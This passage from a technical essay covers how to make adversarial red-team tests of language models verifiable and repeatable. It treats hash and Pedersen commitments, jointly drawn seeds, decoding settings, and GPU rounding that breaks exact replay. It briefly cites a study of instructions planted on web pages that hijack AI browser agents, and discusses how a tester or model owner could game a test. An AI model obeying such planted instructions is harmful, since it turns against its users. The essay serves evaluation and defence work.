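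The parties do have to trust the beacon's operator. An owner in another country may not accept a beacon run by the tester's government, in which case the parties could combine values from several operators. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a verifiable random function for a similar problem, choosing which computers in a network should check a language model's output. Such a function produces a random-looking value that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check. If the key and the input are fixed in advance, the holder can't choose the value, but could still withhold it.

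### What a commitment leaves unproved

A tester who wants the target to pass can commit to a weak attacker, and every hash will still match. The owner of a rival model might suspect this if the tester's government wants to approve the product. A sensible check is to run the committed attacker on a public model with known weaknesses. If it fails there too, a low success rate on the target is little evidence that the target is robust.

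The owner's commitment has a similar gap. It fixes a set of files, but doesn't show that those files produced the replies or that customers get the same model. In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) had a server commit to the model's internal calculations for each reply so that a client could check parts of them, but they caution that their commitment checks "do not establish provenance".

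Commitments also can't rule out unrecorded runs. The tester can open an ordinary customer account and practise on the target for weeks. If every signed turn includes the joint seed, the tester can't pass off a lucky practice run as the official one, because the seed didn't exist during practice. But the tester can still use practice to tune its attacker to this target and fill the goal pool with requests that the target handles badly. The result then fairly measures that attacker on that pool, but may be a poor guide to how the target would fare against anyone else.

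### The cost of opening

The owner can't check anything against the tester's commitment until the tester opens it, but after that the owner can use the revealed attacker to train its model. The training can be simple. In Tava's setup, each successful attack became an example that taught the defender to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answer. The defender still fell behind because the attacker was learning too, and the attacker's success rate in training rose from about 4% in the first three updates to about 40% in the last three. A revealed attacker that stays the same wouldn't have that advantage, so the tester might have to build a new one for the next test.

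The owner already has the 2,000 messages that the attacker sent and can train on those, so opening the commitment to the attacker only adds the ability to generate new messages for goals that were never in the test.

The tester could open everything to a third party that both sides trust, such as an institute in another state. The third party would check the hashes, inspect the attacker and tell the owner only whether everything matched. This works well if such a party exists, but the third party would hold both sides' secrets, and a leak could expose dangerous test questions.

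If the tester commits to each item separately and combines the commitments in a Merkle tree, it can reveal the turn limit, stopping rule and judge without revealing the attacker's weights. This requires less trust than revealing everything. Each item must be hashed with its own secret random value, or the target's owner could work out a short item by hashing guesses until one matches.

The tester can also open a sample of the goals. If it had swapped 20 of the 200 after committing, a random sample of 20 would include at least one swapped goal 89% of the time. The sample should come from a beacon, since a cheating tester that picked its own would open only the goals it had left alone. Sampling doesn't work for the attacker's weights, because the owner can't learn how the attacker behaves from a few thousand numbers out of 14 billion.

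Delayed opening suits an attacker that will soon be out of date. The tester promises to reveal everything after a year, by which time it is using a better attacker. Until then, the owner can't fully check the result, which is hard to accept if its model has just been refused a licence. The tester might also lose the random value *r*, and then nobody could open the commitment. Depositing a sealed copy with a third party on the first day would guard against this.

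### Cryptography for records that must last

A dispute about a test may arise years later, when some of the cryptography may have failed. The full version of Blum's 1981 coin toss depended on the difficulty of factoring a product of two 80-digit primes. Anyone who found the factors could cheat the judge, so Blum set a five-year limit on disputes. Researchers factored a 160-digit number of this type in 2003.

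The problem became more pressing in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use, but it didn't name them either (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

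Outsiders have tried to work out the rest from a US National Security Agency (NSA) advisory. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from its list of algorithms that one family was probably affected. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, found the same list inconclusive because the agency's earlier guidance already contained the same preferences. Two parties designing a test therefore can't tell which tools to drop, but they can check what each tool depends on and avoid relying on any single assumption.

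| Tool | What it depends on | What a successful attack would allow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hash commitment, hiding | The hash reveals nothing about an input that includes a random *r* | Reading an unopened plan |
| Hash commitment, binding | Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash | Opening to a different plan |
| Pedersen commitment, hiding | No unproved assumption | No attack is possible |
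| Pedersen commitment, binding | The difficulty of discrete logarithms | Opening to a different plan |
| Ed25519 signature | Discrete logarithms on an elliptic curve, and a hash function | Forging signatures |
| RSA signature | The difficulty of factoring large numbers, and a hash function | Forging signatures |
| ML-DSA signature (a post-quantum standard) | Problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and a hash function | Forging signatures |
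| SLH-DSA signature (a post-quantum standard) | A hash function alone | Forging signatures |

A Pedersen commitment has the form *C = gᵐhʳ*, where *g* and *h* are public elements of a group, a set of values with a rule for multiplying them. The group has a prime number *q* of elements, and exponents wrap around at *q*. There is some number *x* for which *h = gˣ*, called a discrete logarithm, and nobody must know it. The formula then becomes *C = g^(m + xr)*, and every possible message *m′* fits the same *C* if the random value is:

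*r′ = r + (m − m′)/x*

So *C* reveals nothing about the message, however much computing power the owner has. But a tester who learned *x* could use the same formula to open *C* to any message.

For example, if we take remainders after division by 23 and set *g* = 2 and *h* = 8, then *x* = 3 and *q* = 11. The message 5 with random value 4 gives *C* = 18, and so does the message 0 with random value 2. In a real group, *x* is far too large to find by trial.

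The choice between the two kinds of commitment therefore depends on whether secrecy or binding has to last. A Pedersen commitment hides an unopened secret forever, which could matter for questions about biological weapons, but it stops binding the tester if someone learns to compute discrete logarithms. Hash commitments are simpler and hold up better if the hash function is partly broken. Attacks on hash functions usually start with collisions, in which the attacker constructs two inputs together that share a hash. A tester who committed honestly years earlier would instead have to find a second input that matches a fixed *C*, which is much harder.

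Signatures become unreliable more easily over time. If a signature scheme is broken in 2035, anyone can forge a signature and date it 2027, which also casts doubt on real signatures from 2027. The parties can reduce this risk by signing everything with two schemes that rest on different assumptions. Valsorda notes that the NSA requires the largest version of ML-DSA for sensitive US systems. Its signatures are 4,627 bytes each, so two per turn for the 2,000 turns would take up less than 19 megabytes.

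Newer schemes can also fail. In July 2026, researchers using an Anthropic model significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). In a post quoted by Willison (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green raised the more extreme possibility that AI might undermine all the hard problems public-key cryptography relies on. Even then, a red-teaming record could remain verifiable, because a good hash function is enough to build both commitments and signatures, but the parties would have more trouble sending secrets to a third party. Hurst points out that anyone who recorded today's encrypted traffic will still have a copy after the encryption fails, so a tester who deposits its attacker online should already use post-quantum encryption.

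Old records can stay useful if the parties re-stamp them in time. Suppose they signed a transcript in 2027. In 2030, while that signature scheme is still secure, they hash the transcript together with its signatures, and an independent timestamping service signs the new hash and the date with a current scheme. A forger who breaks the 2027 scheme in 2035 can still produce a signature dated 2027, but the 2030 stamp won't cover it. The parties repeat this before the 2030 scheme weakens. If the old hash function is weakening, they have to hash the original files again with a stronger one, because a new stamp on the old hash would not show which of two files with that hash it stood for.

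Unopened commitments are harder to renew, because the tester has to commit to the same plan again and the owner can't see whether the plan has changed. A third party that holds both openings could check that the plans match.

A stamp shows only that a record existed on that date. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses they found had always existed and that American labs are not the only ones doing such research. If somebody else found the weaknesses earlier, a record stamped in December 2026 might already contain forged signatures. The best defence is a copy of the final hash that the other side, or a third party, has held since the day of the run.

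## What fixed seeds and decoding settings do and do not fix

Drawing the seed jointly stops the tester from trying seeds until one gives a favorable run. A seed also helps make the run repeatable, which would be even more useful, but it doesn't guarantee that a second party who enters the same number will get the same 2,000 replies. With many hosted models, the tester can't set a seed at all.

### From a seed to a word

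A model gives every possible next token a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. Most current software for running models, including vLLM, turns these scores into a choice with the Gumbel-max method, as Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, explain. The sampler uses the seed to generate some random noise for each token, adds it to the token's score, and takes the token with the largest total:

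*chosen token = the i with the largest ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ, where gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ)*

Here *ℓᵢ* is the score of token *i*, *T* is the temperature, and *uᵢ* is a random number between 0 and 1. The double logarithm gives each token exactly its proper probability of being chosen. At temperature 1, the token with the largest total is the one with the smallest value of *−ln(uᵢ)/pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.7 has the smallest value in 70% of cases.

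In the earlier example, the shop's assistant chooses between "above", "over" and "like" with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 produce these probabilities. The table shows one set of noise values at temperature 1, first with the original scores and then with a slightly higher score for "over".

| Token | Score | Noise from the seed | Total | Changed score | New total |
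| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| above | 1.95 | −0.19 | 1.76 | 1.95 | 1.76 |
| over | 0.69 | 1.03 | 1.72 | 0.74 | 1.77 |
| like | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

With the original scores, the sampler picks "above" every time anyone uses this seed. The change raises the probability of "over" by less than one percentage point, but the sampler now picks "over" with the same seed. A small model update or rounding differences between two runs of the same model could cause such a change.

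A seed fixes the random noise used to sample tokens, but not the scores the model gives them. Karvonen and colleagues gave a second machine the recorded text and the same seed, and its choice matched the recorded token at over 98% of positions. That rate is very good for checking a record but too low for reliably regenerating one. If each token matched independently with 98% probability, a fresh 300-token reply would be identical to the original about once in 430 attempts.

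The seed also can't reproduce a run without the code that turns it into noise. Some samplers lay the probabilities end to end and use a single random number to pick a point along the line, so they can choose a different word than another sampler would from the same seed. The parties therefore have to commit to the random number generator and the sampler as well.

### Temperature, top-k and top-p

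Temperature multiplies the noise. At temperature 2, with the noise in the table, "over" scores 2.75 and "above" scores 1.57, so the seed that produced "above" at temperature 1 now produces "over".

Two other common settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps only the *k* tokens with the highest scores. Top-p keeps tokens in order, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities add up to *p*. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* gives an example with three tokens whose probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A top-p of 0.5 keeps the first two and excludes the third. For the shop's assistant, either a top-k of 2 or a top-p of 0.9 would exclude "like", however much noise it got.

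A tiny difference in probability can change which words these filters keep. If the probabilities of "above" and "over" add up to 0.899 instead of 0.9, "like" stays on the list, and some seeds will produce it. The order of the steps also matters. Karvonen and colleagues' algorithm filters first and applies temperature afterwards. With a temperature of 2 and a top-p of 0.9, it would exclude "like". A program that applied temperature first would flatten the probabilities to 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 and keep all three words. Two parties could therefore enter identical settings and still sample from different lists.

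At temperature zero the noise disappears and the seed has no effect, so the output is more stable. In the example, "above" leads by 1.26, so a change of 0.05 wouldn't matter. But for some of the 600,000 target tokens, the top candidates will be nearly tied, and a tiny change can still flip the choice. Google Cloud describes responses at temperature zero as "mostly deterministic".

Setting the temperature to zero also can't make a run reproducible if the input changes. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) tested whether instructions planted on web pages could hijack AI browser agents. During the experiment, the balance on a test bank page changed, so the expected answer was no longer correct, and Saban excluded that task from the main result.

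### A separate seed for each message

Deriving a separate seed for each message from the joint seed *S* keeps a change in one conversation from spreading to the others. If the whole run used one random number generator, an extra token in the target's first reply would shift every later draw.

Besides the goal and turn numbers, the hash should include a role and a candidate number:

*seed = H(S ‖ role ‖ goal ‖ turn ‖ candidate)*

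The role is attacker, target or judge, and the candidate number distinguishes messages the attacker tries at the same turn. As with commitments, each field needs a fixed length. Within a reply, the sampler can derive the noise for each token from the token's position, so a checker can compute the noise for token 250 without repeating the 249 draws before it.

If the connection drops and the tester resends a message, the retry should use the same seed. Otherwise, a timeout would give the attacker another chance at a favorable answer.

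Fixed seeds and decoding settings don't return a conversation to its original course once a reply has changed. If the target's third reply differs, the attacker writes its fourth message using the same random numbers but responding to different text. How much this matters depends on what the attacker reads. In one of Saban's tests, the attacker added random strings of tokens to a prepared message and learned only whether each attempt had succeeded. All 100 attempts failed, so a re-run with the same seed and the same failures would send the same messages, even if the target worded its replies differently. The attacker in the shop example can't work this way, because it needs to read the replies to find out whether a $600 claim goes to a supervisor.

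### Which models still accept these settings

OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) describes the seed setting that OpenAI introduced in November 2023. OpenAI also introduced the system fingerprint, a value returned with each reply that represents the server configuration used to produce it. The seed is still listed as a beta feature in *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for the interface, and OpenAI promises only a best effort at repeatable answers.

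OpenAI recommends a newer interface, Responses, for new projects. According to a user post in the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, Responses has no seed setting. This is an obstacle to testing agents because OpenAI supports tool use with GPT-6.1 Sol only through Responses. If the shop's assistant ran on that model and could look up orders, the tester apparently couldn't fix its seed. Temperature is also unavailable on some models. According to LiteLLM, a program that forwards requests to many providers, OpenAI rejects the setting for GPT-6 Astra.

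Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells users to omit temperature, top-p and top-k, and that some values cause an error. Its list of baseline settings has no seed. Users can still choose how much effort the model puts into its reasoning, but that doesn't make its answers repeatable.

Google deprecated the same three settings in July 2026, and Google Cloud tells customers moving to Gemini 4 to remove them. The seed isn't on the removal list, so Gemini 4 probably still accepts one. Google also promises only a best effort to return the same output when the seed is fixed.

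Some servers ignore a decoding setting instead of rejecting it, which makes the problem harder to notice. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores temperature, according to Firebase, Google's platform for app developers. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same behaviour for Claude Sonnet 5 on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. The transcript may then record a temperature of zero even though the model sampled as usual. To check for this before the run, the tester can send one open-ended prompt 20 times at temperature zero and 20 times at temperature one. If the answers vary equally in both sets, the setting probably does nothing.

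In the running example, the owner controls the server, so it could give the tester a private connection that accepts seeds. The tester would then need evidence that this connection uses the same model and filters that customers get.

### What can change on the owner's server

**Model updates.** The same model name can refer to different models over time. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* recorded that the name "chat-latest" pointed to a new version, and OpenAI plans to keep updating it. Using a specific version name is safer but not always enough. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, and on October 8 it began sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A second party who repeated a September test of Gemini 3.7 Flash in November, with the same model name and seed, would have tested a different model.

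A model can easily become unavailable before a dispute about it is settled. Saban examined six papers on attacks against computer-using agents and found that in four of them the main target was no longer available and the optimised attack texts were unpublished. Saban had also planned to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Anthropic retired it first. The owner's commitment to the weights doesn't solve this, because a hash only identifies a file and can't be used to restore it. The owner also has to promise to keep the weights and the software that ran them until the dispute period ends.

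Anthropic runs safety classifiers on requests to Claude Fable 5.2. If a classifier declines a request, the customer can have another model answer it. Anthropic's support site lists Opus 5 as the current fallback for blocked biology and chemistry requests, and Opus 4.8 for blocked requests about offensive hacking techniques. Red-teaming runs are likely to cover these subjects, so a transcript labelled "Fable 5.2" could contain answers from three models. Updating a classifier, as Anthropic did in August 2026, can also change which requests reach the model, even if the model's weights and the seed stay the same.

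**Hidden text.** The model's owner may put its own instructions before the tester's system prompt. Even a line with today's date changes the input, and therefore the scores. A replay may also lack the model's earlier reasoning. Claude Fable 5.2 returns its reasoning in blocks that the customer sends back with the next message, but Anthropic accepts these blocks only from the account that produced them or a linked one. If a second party sends nine recorded turns from an unlinked account and asks for the tenth, the server silently drops the earlier reasoning, so the model has less context than it did in the original run.

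Many servers save time with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. If the small model gives a drafted token probability *q* and the large model gives it *p*, the server accepts it with probability min(1, *p*/*q*). For example, if *q* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.1, the server keeps the token a third of the time. Otherwise, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability than the small model does. Over many replies, each token appears as often as if the large model were used alone. But the extra draws use up random numbers, so turning on speculative decoding or changing the small model can change the reply for a given seed.

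A system fingerprint can reveal some of these changes. If it differs between the run and the re-run, the parties know that something on the server has changed, but not what changed or whether it affected the answers. If it is the same, they still have to trust the owner that nothing changed, because the owner's server supplies the value.

### One answer out of many

Even if the owner agrees to everything and the seed works perfectly, a fixed seed tests only one of the many answers customers can get to the same message. If the target gives a harmful answer to some request 5% of the time, a single seed will miss it 95% of the time, but a real attacker can ask again. Temperature zero is worse in this respect, because an answer that starts with an unlikely token will never appear, however often the tester repeats the test.

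The objection is weaker for the overall attack success rate. Each message has its own seed, so one run already includes separate random draws for all 200 goals. If every goal had a 30% chance of success, the run would give a rate of about 30%. But a second run with independent draws would succeed on only about 18 of the roughly 60 goals that succeeded in the first.

The parties can get both variety and repeatability by using a list of seeds. They draw *S* jointly, as before, and derive 20 master seeds by hashing *S* with each number from 1 to 20. The tester runs the whole test once with each seed. A second party can then pick any of the 20 runs and try to repeat it. For the request with a 5% chance of a harmful answer, 20 tries would produce at least one harmful answer 64% of the time, and 60 tries about 95% of the time.

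Twenty runs need 12 million target tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, the replies would cost $480, not counting the model's reasoning or the input. That is cheap for a test that might decide whether a company can sell its model abroad. A tester limited to 2,000 replies would have a harder choice between more seeds and more goals, since 20 seeds would leave enough replies for only ten goals.

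The parties should draw a new list of seeds for each new test, because the target's owner could patch the particular answers that known seeds produce. They should keep the old list for checking old results. If the target doesn't accept seeds, the tester can still use the list for the attacker and the judge and run the test 20 times. The 20 runs would show how much the results vary, but a second party couldn't repeat any one of them exactly.

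## Why the same seed can still give different text: rounding, batching and hardware

A model's scores, and so the text it produces from a given seed, can differ between two runs even if the owner has changed nothing on the server. The differences come from rounding, and they depend on what else the server is doing and which chips it uses.

### Rounding and the order of a sum

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. BF16, the usual format for running language models, keeps eight significant binary digits, equivalent to between two and three decimal digits. The next number after 1 that BF16 can hold is about 1.0078, so anything in between has to be rounded to one or the other.

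This makes the result of a sum depend on its order. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

- If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is closer to 1.0078 than to 1, so the answer is 1.0078.
- If it starts with 1 + 0.0016, it gets 1.0016, which rounds to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1.

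In ordinary arithmetic, (*a* + *b*) + *c* always equals *a* + (*b* + *c*). With this kind of rounding, the two can differ, so the addition is called non-associative. More digits make the errors smaller but don't remove them. FP32, which has 24 significant binary digits, gives the same answer for both orders in the example above. But *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) shows eight numbers that give 102 different totals when added in random orders, even at a higher precision than FP32.

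A language model computes each score from sums of thousands of products, and each layer's results feed into the next. This usually happens on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip with many cores that work at the same time. A small program called a kernel controls how the cores divide an operation. To add 4,096 products, one kernel might add them in sequence, while another adds four blocks of 1,024 and then combines the subtotals. Both methods are correct, but they round at different points.

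### How other customers affect the answer

A server saves time by processing many requests together in a batch. If the batch is large, each core can handle whole sums for its share of the requests, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores. The order of addition for the tester's message can therefore depend on how many other messages the server is handling.

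Thinking Machines Lab identifies this as the main reason nearly all hosted models give varying answers at temperature zero. The tester's own traffic also affects how requests are batched. If the tester runs all 200 conversations at once and a second party later repeats a single disputed goal, the batches will probably differ even if the server has no other customers.

The timing of a GPU's cores, a more common explanation, is usually not the cause. Cores finish in an unpredictable order, but this changes the order of additions only if each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, which programmers call atomic addition. Most kernels instead store the partial results and combine them in a fixed order, and a typical language model uses no atomic additions when it writes text. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly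 the same result every time. It quotes a passage in which Yuan and colleagues attribute the differences to core timing as an example of the mistake.

The owner can record or control batch size. If thread timing were the main cause instead, nobody could repeat a run exactly without rewriting the kernels.

### A thousand answers to one question

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, an open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

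All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The remaining differences started later, so a 300-token limit would probably have produced fewer than 80 versions. When the team switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

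### How often rounding changes a word

Rounding usually doesn't change the output because the most probable token is well ahead. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the top two scores at 2.6 million positions, using three models with three to eight billion parameters. The median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model. But at about 1% of positions the gap was below 0.1, so the leading token was at most 11% more probable than the runner-up.

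The researchers then ran the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, the A100, L40S and H100. With BF16, changing the GPU typically shifted the gap by about 0.06. In the earlier example, where the shop assistant narrowly chose "above", a shift of that size could be enough to change the word to "over".

Cooper and colleagues' figures suggest that such a shift has about a 0.2% to 0.5% chance of changing any one token at temperature zero. For a 300-token reply, the chance that at least one token changes is then roughly 40% to 80%. The real figure may be somewhat lower, since their estimates of this kind were typically about one and a half times what they measured. In their tests, between 31% and 100% of the questions got a different answer on at least one of the three GPU types. On a single type, up to 25% of paired runs differed only because the server had grouped the requests differently.

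Differences that look like hardware noise can come from a change in the prompt. The prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, and when Cooper and colleagues ran tests that continued past midnight, up to 38% of prompts produced different answers on GPUs that otherwise agreed. They had to fix the date before they could measure the effect of the hardware.

### Why reasoning models vary more

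Models that reason at length before answering have more chances to diverge. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with seven or eight billion parameters at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, combining two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. The table shows the standard deviation across these set-ups for a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and an ordinary one, Qwen2.5-7B. AIME'24 and MATH500 are sets of maths problems.

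| Model and test | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Answer length, BF16 | Answer length, FP32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning model, AIME'24 | 9.2 points | 0 | 9,190 tokens | 0 |
| Reasoning model, MATH500 | 1.0 points | 0.1 points | 2,774 tokens | 139 tokens |
| Ordinary model, AIME'24 | 1.7 points | 0 | 211 tokens | 0 |
| Ordinary model, MATH500 | 0.8 points | 0 | 53 tokens | 0 |

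The 9.2 points amount to only about three problems, because AIME'24 has 30 problems worth 3.3 points each. MATH500 is closer in size to a test with 200 goals. With BF16, the reasoning model's answers to more than 90% of the MATH500 problems diverged at some point between set-ups, but its accuracy varied by only about one point. A second party could therefore fail to reproduce most of the answers word for word and still get nearly the same score. Scores may vary more in an adaptive attack, because a changed reply also changes the attacker's next message, whereas each maths problem is independent of the others.

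The probabilities tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two, and more with small batches than with large ones. In one case where two answers diverged, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one set-up, but in another "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%.

Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for anyone who reports a single run at temperature zero, although it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. In the running example, the target reasons for thousands of tokens before each 300-token reply, so two runs could easily diverge before the visible text begins, and the tester may not be able to see where.

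### What batch invariance costs

To make a model batch-invariant, engineers have to keep the order of additions the same in every sum that the batch size could affect. This is hardest in attention, the step that combines information from earlier tokens. Suppose there are 1,000 of them. Ordinary software might divide them into four blocks of 250 when the server is quiet and use fewer, larger blocks when it is busy. A batch-invariant kernel uses the same block size however busy the server is. If that size is 256, for example, it always makes three full blocks and one of 232.

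This makes the server slower because it can no longer choose the fastest kernel for each situation. vLLM and SGLang, a similar program, each keep one conservative kernel per operation in their repeatable modes, according to *Detent* (2026). Estimates of the cost vary widely:

- Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 short answers with an eight-billion-parameter model. This took 26 seconds normally, 55 with its first batch-invariant version and 42 after it improved the attention kernel.
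- LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang's mode was 34% slower on average with the two faster of its three attention programs.
- *BlockLock* (2026) found that vLLM's mode took more than twice as long as its default in tests with batches of four. Keeping the batch's shape constant, so that the ordinary kernels always add in the same order, took only 5% to 7% longer.
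- DeepSeek's technical report on its V4 models describes the overhead of its own batch-invariant kernels as minimal, and as negligible while the model writes its answer, as Cankaya notes.

DeepSeek's result suggests that the slowdown comes mostly from kernels that nobody has yet optimised. Even the slow versions would be fast enough for a single test. In *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed repeatable output slowed a whole batch of 11 by 56%, to about 415 tokens per second. At that rate, the 600,000 target tokens in the running example would take 24 minutes. It makes sense to run the test on a separate server, because an owner would object much more to slowing down every customer's requests.

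The parties shouldn't assume that a mode works because the software offers it. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as a beta. *Vosti* (2026) compared the scores a model computes while writing a token with those it computes when reading the same text back. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the two sets of scores matched in every case with vLLM's mode and with SGLang's mode using one attention program, but in only 3 of 384 cases with SGLang's mode using another. A checker who fed recorded answers back into that last setup would see differences even if the owner had been honest.

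Batch invariance doesn't guarantee the same output on different hardware. Even with batch-invariant kernels, splitting each layer's calculations across a different number of GPUs can change the output, according to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*. Cooper and colleagues nearly eliminated the differences between GPU types by restricting the main calculations to basic instructions that follow the same published standard on every chip. In their tests on three models and four sets of questions, only one answer still differed between GPU types, and they traced the difference to an attention kernel they had not replaced.

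### Recording the conditions instead

Cankaya asked whether a checker could get exactly the same numbers from ordinary software without slowing the server down. The tests used unmodified vLLM and another common program, Hugging Face Transformers, mostly with prompts of about 10,000 tokens. To compare text generation under different conditions, Cankaya fed the models the same recorded tokens, so that one changed token couldn't affect everything after it.

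| What changed | Effect on the model's numbers |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | None, apart from one type of kernel |
| Another card of the same GPU type, from another cloud company | None |
| H100 replaced by H200 | None |
| A100 replaced by H100 or L40S | Different |
| Whole layers placed on one, two or four GPUs in sequence | None |
| NVIDIA's CUDA software updated from 12.8 to 12.9 on an A100 | None |
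| CUDA updated from 11.8 to 12.1 | Internal values changed by 1% to 5% |
| Number of other requests in the batch | Usually different |
| Text of the other requests | None |

Neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, sometimes gave identical results, and batch size had no effect when the model was processing a prompt of more than about 4,000 tokens. Most conversations in the running example are too short to benefit from this.

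Cankaya concludes that a checker can reproduce the numbers exactly if the owner records five things:

1. The type of GPU.
2. The exact weights, in the number format the owner actually used.
3. How the owner divided the model between GPUs, both for reading the prompt and for writing the answer.
4. The versions of all the software, including any custom kernels.
5. The batch size at every step.

The first four rarely change during a test. Recording the fifth takes one whole number per step, or about 1.2 megabytes for 600,000 target tokens at two bytes each. The text of the other requests has no effect, so the owner can share the batch sizes without revealing what its customers wrote. If the server reads some prompts while writing other answers in the same step, the owner also has to record which stage each request was at and how long it was.

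The exception in the table was a kernel that used atomic addition. Cankaya ran Qwen3-8B in two compressed formats, AWQ and GPTQ, which store the weights with fewer digits. AWQ gave identical results every time. GPTQ did too, until Cankaya turned off vLLM's usual kernel for that format. vLLM then used an older kernel with atomic additions, and repeated runs diverged because of the timing of the cores. Kimi-K2-Thinking was the only model in the tests that never repeated exactly, and Cankaya traced that to the kernel that unpacks its compressed weights.

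Such kernels are now rare, but an owner who wanted an excuse for mismatches could choose one on purpose. The parties should therefore agree on the permitted kernels when they commit to the test plan, and run a few messages twice beforehand to check that the outputs match.

### Reproducing a GPU's arithmetic on an ordinary processor

A second party that has the weights and the record but no access to the same GPUs could, in principle, imitate every rounding step on an ordinary processor. This is hard because NVIDIA doesn't fully document how its tensor cores, the parts of the chip that multiply matrices, add up their products.

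In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) inferred how chips add products from the chips' behaviour. They made selected products cancel each other and checked whether the final result was the same as if those products had been absent. If it was, the chip must have added them together before adding the rest. In other tests, they added smaller and smaller numbers to large ones that cancelled, to find when the small numbers disappeared from the result.

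Researchers have found that for 16-bit numbers, an A100 adds eight products to a running total and then adds the next eight, while an H100 adds all 16 at once. Suppose the first eight products include 60,000 and −60,000, the next eight include 0.0005, and the rest are zero. By these rules, an A100 cancels the large numbers first and returns 0.0005. An H100 lines up all the products with the largest one, cuts off the digits that don't fit, including the 0.0005, and returns 0.

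The simulator built from these rules matched the GPUs exactly on 100,000 random multiplications of small matrices, but it doesn't cover attention or a whole model. Cankaya's program, which builds on other studies of the same chips, reproduces complete layers of Qwen3-4B. This required copying details well beyond the tensor cores, including a four-gigabyte table of the GPU's outputs for a single function and a list of which kernel NVIDIA's software uses for each matrix size.

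The program exactly reproduced one of the two main parts of a layer on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. On an A100, it also matched the other part, attention, at 4,000 tokens, and a full pass through the model at 32 and 250 tokens. On an H100, it failed to match one operation for a 100-token input because NVIDIA's software had switched to a proprietary kernel. This did not happen at 250 tokens or more.

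These results are for Qwen3-4B, a small, dense model, which means it uses all its parameters for every token. Most leading models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Cankaya found that mixture-of-experts models also gave identical results when run repeatedly on GPUs, and expects the program to extend to them, but hasn't built that version. All the tests used NVIDIA chips, so they don't cover models that run on Google's or Amazon's chips.

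Speed may be a bigger problem. Badash and colleagues' simulator took about 50 seconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro processor. At that speed, recomputing the whole running example would take nearly three years if the target uses 100 billion parameters per token and the attacker's messages are as long as the replies. On the same assumptions, Cankaya's planning figures, which allow for emulation being ten times slower than ordinary calculation, imply about 41 hours on one large server processor. The simulator's code was not optimised and the Apple chip is much less powerful, but the gap is almost 600-fold, and the 41 hours is an estimate, not a measurement. A checker could recompute only a sample of the replies, or rent the right type of GPU and finish far sooner.

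### Who can use these methods

For a party that has the weights and a full record of how the server ran, numerical nondeterminism is now mostly an engineering problem. The party can address it during the test by using batch-invariant kernels, or afterwards by recreating the recorded batches on the same type of GPU. In the running example, this party is the model owner, who already knows which model gave the answers.

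Rounding remains a barrier for the tester, which has only an interface and can't see or choose the batch size or the type of GPU. If it resends a message and gets a different reply, the cause could be rounding, an unannounced update or a swapped model, and the tester can't tell which from the reply alone. *LLM-42* describes repeatable output as largely confined to debugging and verification, so the tester can't expect it from an ordinary customer account.

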